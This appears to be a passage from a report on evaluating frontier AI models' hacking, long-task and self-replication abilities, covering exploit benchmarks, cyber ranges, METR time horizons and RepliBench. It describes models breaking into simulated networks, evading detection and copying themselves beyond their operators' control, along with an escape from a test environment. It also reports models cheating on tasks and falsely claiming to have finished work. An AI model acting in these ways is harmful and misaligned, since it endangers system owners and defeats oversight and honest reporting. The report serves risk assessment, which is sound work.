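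Irregular also ran 22 narrower tests, called Atomic Challenges, in three fields. Astra's average success rate was 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. In evasion, or avoiding detection, the rate rose only from 51% to 52%, a difference between fields that a single score for "hacking" would not have shown. The small gain in evasion matters for the theft of customer records, where the last step was to remove the data without setting off alarms. On ten longer scenarios that combine several steps, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

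Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, while OpenAI says Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both statements may be true, since Irregular tested without public internet access and OpenAI's specialists gave the model web access and dozens of helpers. Neither defines "hardened" precisely enough for an outsider to compare the targets. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level also depends on the word "hardened", and in September 2026 the company decided that Astra had reached that level.

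### When the answers are already public

Most tests below the zero-day level use publicly documented flaws. A model's training data may include the report, the patch and even a working exploit, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated test may measure the model's recall instead of its ability to work out a solution.

OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench. Sol had scored 78.5%, but Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same engine, and used that one to take control. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject this kind of substitution.

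It's debatable whether the episode should count against the model. An attacker doesn't care whether the model recalled an exploit from memory, and many computers run old software. If the assessor wants to know how dangerous Astra is to people who don't update their software, recall is part of the capability. But OpenAI's Critical level concerns flaws that nobody has written about, so the perfect score is nearly useless for judging whether Astra has reached that level.

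OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's remedy, a new internal version of the test with 20 high-severity V8 flaws. All of them became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The agent had to run its own code in V8 or in official Linux releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

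Contamination can't be assumed to explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because the targets had changed and apparently the scoring had too. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws equals 7.8 flaws, so it must be an average over repeated attempts, while the original test counts the best result of five. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the best-of-five rule alone would raise the success rate to about 92%. The real effect is smaller because some flaws are much harder than others, but it could still explain a good part of the gap. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control, in which case nobody could score 100%.

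Another explanation for Sol's low score is that the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol reached 11.5%, which makes Astra's score on the new set between three and four times Sol's instead of seven times. Either way, the gap is far wider than on the original ExploitBench, where Sol was already close to the top. To measure contamination properly, an assessor would need two sets of equally difficult flaws, one from before the training data ends and one from after, tested under the same rules.

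Scores for the later GPT-6.2 Astra show how easily such comparisons can go wrong. Infobae reports that the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on V8 and Chrome flaws from June to August 2026, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This appears from the description to be the same set of flaws, but OpenAI's September figure for GPT-6 Astra was 39.0%, so the flaws, the scoring or the settings may have changed.

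Chance is another possible explanation. All the published scores are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit ten attempts at each of 20 flaws. With 200 attempts per model, two runs of an identical test could easily differ by five points. The fair comparison for 53.5% is therefore 31.5%, not 39.0%. Even that may exaggerate the improvement if the newer model's training data included reports on the summer's flaws. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Irregular's tests found no improvement between the two models.

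Test authors can also avoid contamination by writing the software themselves. SRE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 private programs. This works only while the programs stay private, and it doesn't keep the test difficult. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

### How quickly the tests wear out

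A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. The table shows how much room for improvement was left in September 2026.

| Test | What the agent must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Trigger a known flaw | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known flaw, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
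| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit a recently published flaw | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw, without partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws that are nearly all zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Break into current products | 15% | 38% |

The easier tests have not stayed useful for long. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had retired the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench that it had used to judge that level. ExploitBench was useful for testing Sol, but Astra saturated it. Constantin (2026), the founder of a company that sells AI attack testing, claims an even faster pace. He reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's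 retirement of its tests also suggests that models are outgrowing them quickly.

ExploitGym has stayed informative for longer, perhaps because it gives no partial credit and includes so many different targets. GPT-6 Cyber still failed more than half of the tasks. But some of the remaining tasks may be impossible, so a test can stop being informative well before any model reaches 100%. Whole-network tests don't seem to stay hard for long either. The UK's AI Security Institute expected that no model released in 2026 would break into one of its simulated networks, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

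Testers are turning to real, unpatched software mainly because it solves both problems. Nobody can have published the solution to an undiscovered flaw, and vendors keep making their products harder to attack. A success is also easier to interpret, because an exploit for the current version of a popular database endangers its users, while a solved puzzle only suggests that such an exploit might be possible.

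The drawback of using real software is that scores are hard to compare over time. If the tester always uses the latest version, this year's model faces different targets from last year's, and a lower score may only mean that the software has improved. If the tester freezes the versions, as Irregular did to compare Sol and Astra on the same snapshot, the flaws eventually become public and the set becomes outdated. One sensible compromise is to run both old and new models on each new set, which costs more but allows a comparison that doesn't depend on scores from earlier tests.

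### Disclosing the flaws

Unlike a puzzle, real software can contain a zero-day that would let a tester break into other people's computers, and a tester who finds one should help to fix it. The normal practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and keeps the details secret while they prepare a fix. OpenAI and Irregular both say they are doing this with the flaws that Astra found, and neither has named the affected products. OpenAI also had Astra write reports and patches for the browser and kernel flaws.

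Keeping the product and the flaw secret is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result. The best substitute is confirmation from the software's maintainers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Firefox and found 81 that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Mozilla's response is much stronger evidence than a score from OpenAI alone, because Mozilla knows the code and had to decide whether each report was worth acting on.

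Those 81 reports also show how an assessment can burden others. If one engineer needed two days to confirm and repair each flaw, the batch would take 162 working days. Mozilla employs people to do this, but many widely used libraries depend on a few volunteers. An assessor should therefore check every finding before sending it, remove duplicates, and offer a patch where possible.

Before the first run, someone has to decide who will confirm the findings, where the exploits will be stored and who may see them, how long the maintainers will have, and what happens if they never reply. Care is still needed after a fix comes out, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The results on recently published flaws suggest that an agent can sometimes turn that knowledge into a working exploit before everyone has installed the update.

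## Testing whole attacks in simulated networks

To steal a company's customer records, an agent has to do more than exploit a flaw in one database. It has to find out which machines exist, use its access to one to reach the next, recognise a useful password and keep track of it for hours. Testers study whether agents can combine these steps in simulated networks, or cyber ranges. Results have changed quickly. In April 2026, the best model completed a weakly defended range at the UK's AI Security Institute in three of ten attempts. In December, the institute reported that two newer models had completed a much harder range in every run that finished.

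### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent has a 95% chance at each. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, it completes the attack 0.95³², or about 19%, of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. The more reliable agent succeeds almost four times as often, even though the two agents' scores on a single-task test would differ by only four percentage points.

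Real agents differ from this calculation, mainly because they can retry. If the agent can repeat each failed step once, with the same chance as before, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to about 92%. But a retry helps only if the agent notices the failure and tries something different. An agent that has misunderstood the layout of the network may keep making the same mistake. And if one step is beyond the agent's ability, every run will stop there, however reliable the agent is on the other steps.

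GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's narrow network-attack tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range. If a long attack were just 32 of those narrow tasks in a row, Sol would complete about 14% of attacks without retries and 89% with one retry per step. The two tests used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but Sol probably failed because of something the narrow tasks didn't test.

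One possible explanation is that each step depends on the ones before it. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has gained the ability to read files on a machine but needs to run commands there for its next step. An exploit that works in isolation may also fail from the agent's new position in the network, because the network blocks a connection or the machine lacks a tool.

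Jiang and colleagues measured how often agents failed partway through an attack, using ranges with three vulnerable machines, each in a different part of the network. Among runs that broke into the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the attack. If the other two machines were equally difficult and success on one was independent of success on the other, the agents broke into each one between 73% and 87% of the time. At those rates, an attack with ten such steps would succeed only 4% to 25% of the time.

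### How testers build and score a range

The AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company network with weak defences. The agent must take sensitive data from a protected internal database. To build a range like this, testers set up the machines, accounts and services, plant weaknesses that form a route from the starting point to the target, and check that the route works. The route in The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

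According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, and an agent earns credit for each one it reaches. The agent runs in an ordinary loop with standard security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). When the history gets too long, the software running the agent condenses it, so a long attack also tests whether the agent can retain details from many hours earlier.

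Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The three successful runs account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged almost 18 steps each. Testers should report both the success rate and the average number of steps, because neither figure alone shows how often a model finishes and how far it gets when it fails.

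Testers can give partial credit only if the range has a planned route, because otherwise they have no list of steps to count. Even with a planned route, an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut may miss milestones it could easily have reached.

Building ranges by hand is also slow, so there are few of them, and an agent that does well on one may simply suit that network. RangeFactory uses AI agents to build them automatically:

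1. One group of agents breaks into isolated copies of vulnerable software and records what access each break-in requires and what access it provides. This worked for 239 of the 257 copies they tried.
2. Another group joins these break-ins into chains of three, so that each supplies what the next one needs, and places them in an imitation of a company network.
3. A further agent, which has the instructions for each separate break-in, attempts the whole attack. The system keeps the range only if this agent succeeds.

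Of 1,840 candidate ranges, 1,148 were kept. They contain 287 different attack chains, each in four networks with different numbers of other machines. The trial attack excludes ranges that are impossible to complete. Failures on many single tasks are hard to interpret because the task itself may be impossible. But the trial probably also makes the collection easier, because it excludes every range the trial agent could not finish within one hour and 300 turns, including some that a better agent might have completed. All the flaws are public, and some date from 2010, so models may have seen them in training.

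### Later results on the institute's ranges

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although an earlier report by gentic.news reported 2 of 10.

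A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can double its success rate on complete attacks, which can look like a sudden jump in ability. If an attack has 32 independent steps, raising the reliability per step from 96.3% to 98.4% raises the success rate from 30% to 60%. A jump of that size may also be partly luck. If two identical models each succeed 45% of the time and are each run ten times, their numbers of successes will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

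### What the agent knows at the start

An agent's score on a range can depend heavily on how much the testers tell it. An agent may be able to carry out an attack but fail to work out what to do. A criminal who already knew the target could tell it, so a low score could understate the danger of that person using the agent. Jiang and colleagues varied how much information they gave agents on their ranges, as well as the length of the attack and the size of the network.

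AgentCyberRange (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an open test from Fudan University, also varies how much information agents receive. It divides an attack into two parts. In the web part, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the network part, they start with a way into one of eight company-like networks, which have 156 internal machines in total, and try to extend their access. At the lowest level, an agent in the network part receives only the address of the entry point. The next level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the specific flaws and some hints.

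The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Even with these hints, it failed more than half of the network tasks, so finding the flaws was only part of its difficulty.

Liu and colleagues found that agents missed parts of the web applications that had no obvious link to them. They also failed partway through attacks with many steps, and an agent that succeeded in one run might fail the next under the same conditions. Some of the networks had antivirus software, decoy machines to catch intruders or an operator who reacted to suspicious behaviour. The agents fell for decoys and left signs that could alert defenders, although they sometimes altered their attacks enough to get past a machine's defences. The agents also found flaws that the researchers had not known about,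 including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

The agents' task was to find as many flaws as possible, but an attacker may need only one, so the web score of 16.1% is not an agent's chance of breaking into a company. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models, so its scores don't show what the best agents can now do. The weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found, above all in avoiding detection, are still worth testing in newer models.

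### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute designed Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, to be much harder than The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the institute built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review it. The article describes three separately administered parts of the network, which handle ordinary business, system management, and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the computers.

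Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the agent to find, but the designers planted none in Zero Energy. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no information beyond its objective. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part and prove it by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. Like the flag in a capture-the-flag task, the hash is easy to check.

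The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The time and cost in many headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took roughly a third of the median time. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months the institute spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with creating it, so it doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

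Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this range reliably, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty. How the models succeeded may matter more than the count. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them experimentally, combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Recalling a published attack would not have been enough, so contamination is a less likely explanation here than on many single-task tests.

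Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as the institute notes, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The results show a large difference between the models under the same conditions, but they do not show that Zero Energy is beyond Sol's ability.

### How the caveats affect the conclusion

The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The institute calls this starting position "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models began as if they already had a foothold, though they still had no login details.

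The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they would get in. A model that gained entry half the time and then always succeeded would complete only half of its attacks from outside. The error doesn't explain the gap between the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage. It is also somewhat realistic, because real networks contain configuration mistakes too. In the next version, the institute plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the head start mattered.

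Protective software ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system investigated alarms, shut accounts or disconnected machines. As a rough illustration, suppose that defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the intruder. A 15.4-hour attack would escape them about 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack only about 1% of the time. The true chance could be much higher or lower, and an agent that tried to stay hidden might work more slowly. Astra's success rate at evasion in Irregular's tests was only 52%, which gives some reason to doubt that it would stay hidden. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

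The simulated network also lacked some technical protections. The institute turned off a group of Windows features that isolate sensitive data such as login credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. This may have made it easier for the models to collect credentials. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, so the computers were more than two months behind on updates. Both points weaken the claim that the models beat a fully hardened network, though they matter less for a company that is slow to install updates.

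The objective was narrow. Administrative control would put an attacker in a strong position to steal data or stop the company's work, but the models did neither. They also didn't have to keep their access after someone tried to remove them. An agent trying to steal customer records might still have the hardest part left to do, because it would have to find the right files and take them out unnoticed.

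Help Net Security reports that the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or clutter from old systems. A larger company would have more places for an attacker to get lost, but also more forgotten machines and more employees who make mistakes. It is therefore hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder for the models to attack. Haigh believes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

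The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This was the right choice for a test of capability, but it means the result can't be used to estimate what a criminal could do with an ordinary account.

Other conditions probably limited the models, including the lack of internet access. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent might also have improved the results. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair for these models' skill on Zero Energy itself, although GPT-6.2 Astra could only have become faster or cheaper there. But 12 out of 12 is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because the head start and the lack of defenders made the test easier than a real attack might be.

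These caveats also affect the case for OpenAI's Critical rating, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, with only a general goal. The institute thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. The evidence is clearest for the general goal, because the models received only an objective, and fairly clear for novelty, because they developed their own methods on a network with no planted route. It is weaker for an attack from start to finish, because of the router error, and for a hardened target, because protections were missing and there were no defenders. Testing those two parts of the definition requires the agent to start outside a fully protected network while a security team tries to stop it.

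## Testing long unaided work and self-copying

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to beat Zero Energy without help. An agent that can work alone for that long might also manage other harmful projects that take sustained effort, such as copying itself onto computers its operator doesn't control and keeping the copies running. Testers use METR's time horizon to measure the general ability to finish long tasks. They test self-copying separately, and most of those tests cover only one part of the process.

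### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

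1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, which was a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.
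3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Each time t doubles, the logit of p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by β.

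For example, we can estimate how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed at a 16-hour task. METR (2026) gives its 50% horizon on the original set of tasks as 289 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Between 27 and 289 minutes, task length doubles 3.42 times and the logit of the success rate falls from 1.39 to 0, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 logits per doubling. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, which gives a logit of −0.70 and a predicted success rate of about 33%.

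| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

These numbers illustrate the method and come from an older suite, so they don't describe current agents. The first and last rows are also extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

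### What the number means

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can keep running. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The work must also form a single connected task. METR considers a thousand separate one-hour maths problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times.

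Agents can also complete tasks longer than their horizon. On the figures above, Opus 4.5 would complete a third of tasks more than three times as long as its horizon. Letting it retry would help less than that figure suggests, because much of the variation in success is between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

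Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. Unreliability is a good reason not to let an agent manage a company's accounts, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker who loses nothing by failing can still use an agent that fails half the time. Where a failure would alert the defenders, the 80% horizon is the better guide.

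### How fast the horizon has grown

METR originally found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. The models hadn't changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and an early version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

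The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because those people would have needed longer than those who finished.

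The doubling time is less affected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data. The reanalysis is a blog post with mostly AI-written code, so it deserves some caution, but the basic point is easy to verify by hand.

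### Why the measure ran out near 16 hours

To find where an agent's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

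The curve's shallow slope makes this worse. With Opus 4.5's slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would complete 60% of them. On 31 such tasks, chance alone would often move the result by nine percentage points, so a tester could easily miss a doubling of the horizon. Newer models may have steeper curves, which would help, but somebody would still have to write the longer tasks and pay people to spend days on each.

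METR released a larger suite on 20 November 2026. The full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newspapers and websites have reported the main results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

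The best available figure for the time horizon in December 2026 is a working week, or 40 hours, but it is rough. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people. If those estimates were wrong by the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

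### From tidy tasks to messy ones

METR's usual tasks are self-contained software problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

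METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. Horizons again grew exponentially, but from different starting points, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An assessor therefore can't apply the software figure to a task such as running a fraud.

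Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between measured time horizons and performance on real work, even within software. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

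Part of this gap comes from the definition, because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam accepts that a specialist might need only a tenth as long for the same job, which would still leave a three- or fourfold difference. His comparison also relies on horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The direction of the gap is better supported, because OpenAI's success rates on longer research tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours in October, far below a working week.

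In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace workers or cause disasters. He draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. Programs score them automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. His conclusion seems too strong for software work, where progress on tidy tasks has come with growing use. But the lack of realism is a serious problem for using a time horizon to predict self-copying. An escaped agent would have to pay for its computers and deal with people trying to stop it, and one careless step could expose it.

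### The four parts of self-copying

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests self-copying more directly. The institute worked backwards from an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet to the abilities this would require. It used a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The institute identified four main abilities, which it tests with 20 families of tasks. The agents work in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

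| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider, or pass an identity check | Good at using providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, but failed the identity check completely |
| Obtaining model weights (the model's parameters) | Move a set of weights off a server with security of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
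| Replicating onto computers | Set up a working copy that can then make another | Struggled to set up a robust copy from scratch |
| Persisting | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to maintain access |

The institute tested seven models. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 families, and for 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is generous, like ExploitBench's best-of-five rule, because an agent would meet it even if each independent attempt had only a 7% chance of success.

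Models may also have failed some tasks because they were unwilling to do them. They sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. The scores may therefore understate the models' ability.

The institute has since reported that the success rate on its self-copying tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. It had expected the identity check in particular to get easier as models became better at generating images.

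### Why passing the parts isn't enough

The chances of success at each ability multiply together, as they do for the steps of a long cyberattack. An agent with a 60% chance at each of the four abilities would succeed at all four about 13% of the time without retries. An agent that averaged 60% but had no chance at one of them would never succeed at all four.

Separate tests also give the agent a clean start each time. In a real attempt, it would have to install its copy on whatever machine it had obtained, using whatever money it had left. RangeFactory's agents often failed at similar points, when moving from one break-in to the next. The AI Security Institute claims only that a model which can't do every part probably can't copy itself in the wild. Even that may not hold if a person helps, for example by passing the identity check for the agent.

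Component tests can still predict performance on the whole task reasonably well, as Huang and colleagues found with their simulated cases of lost control. To find out whether that holds for self-copying, researchers would have to run complete attempts and compare the results with those of the component tests.

Some newer studies get closer to this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a copy only if it works and includes the weights, the application code and the environment they run in, all deployed on another machine without supervision. In one test, an agent must keep an AI service available as demand changes. A new test adds a process that automatically shuts services down at regular intervals to reclaim resources. These tests help show whether an agent will copy itself as a way of doing its job, despite limits on resources or an instruction not to spread.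 But the agent presumably has access to the machines already, so the tests leave out the hardest parts of an escape.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) combines self-copying with hacking, and includes a chain of copies across machines in different locations. It considers both an agent that spreads on its own initiative and an "AI worm", malicious software that a person releases on purpose. It warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release such a worm. Hacking matters here because using a hacked computer requires no payment or identity check, and every model failed at the identity check in 2025.

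*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, calls the evidence on self-copying speculative and conflicting. It compares two 2025 studies. One, by Pan and colleagues, used a few integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that agents can copy themselves, while the other tested separate subtasks and found weak evidence that they can't. Neither showed an agent repeatedly copying itself, without human help, past a realistic series of obstacles. Because both studies used older models, the review is more useful for identifying gaps in testing than for judging what agents can do now.

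### What a full test would need

A full test would make the agent obtain its own weights from a realistic replica of a developer's systems, with working defences, or give it the weights at the start if the model is open. The agent would then have to obtain computers from simulated providers that charge money, check identities and act on complaints. Each copy should have to repeat the whole process, for at least two generations, because a first copy might work only with passwords or tools that it can't pass on. The test should last for weeks, with people trying to find the copies and shut them down.

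The results should include how long each copy kept running, what it cost to run, how much it earned and every time a tester stepped in. Testers can use a harmless file in place of the real weights during the theft. Nothing may reach the real internet, which limits how realistic the money-making and the providers can be. This is partly why the institute describes such tests as a significant challenge.

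### How much the response matters

Developers and governments give self-copying different weight. OpenAI studies it without setting a threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its threshold. The AI Security Institute thinks the consequences could range from a nuisance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It also thinks they may be especially hard to reverse. Their severity depends largely on how quickly people could find and remove the copies.

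There are good reasons to expect a fairly quick response to an escaped copy. The largest models need expensive servers, which relatively few companies rent out, and those companies can ask for identification and close accounts. A developer that discovers a theft can tell them what to look for. An escaped copy also has to earn enough to pay for its servers while competing with people who use similar models openly.

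On the other hand, no developer can recall an open-weight model, and smaller models run on ordinary machines that nobody watches closely. Some people might host a copy for profit or out of sympathy for it. Providers in different countries may not cooperate, and the owner of a hijacked computer may not notice. Defenders would also have to find every copy to eliminate the agent.

How quickly defenders remove copies can determine whether the same agent spreads or dies out. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each copy makes a new one every ten days. If defenders remove copies after five days on average, each makes half a new copy on average, and 100 copies shrink to about 3 in five generations. If removal takes 15 days, each makes one and a half, and the 100 grow to about 760. Even a shrinking population could do damage before it died out, so quick removal reduces the danger of an AI worm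 less than it reduces the danger of permanent escape.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of a developer's test environment. It provides little evidence about whether they could have stayed out, which would have required computers, money and a way to avoid removal. Developers and cloud providers could test their ability to remove such agents with a drill in which one team sets up a harmless deployment under a false name and another has to find it and shut it down.

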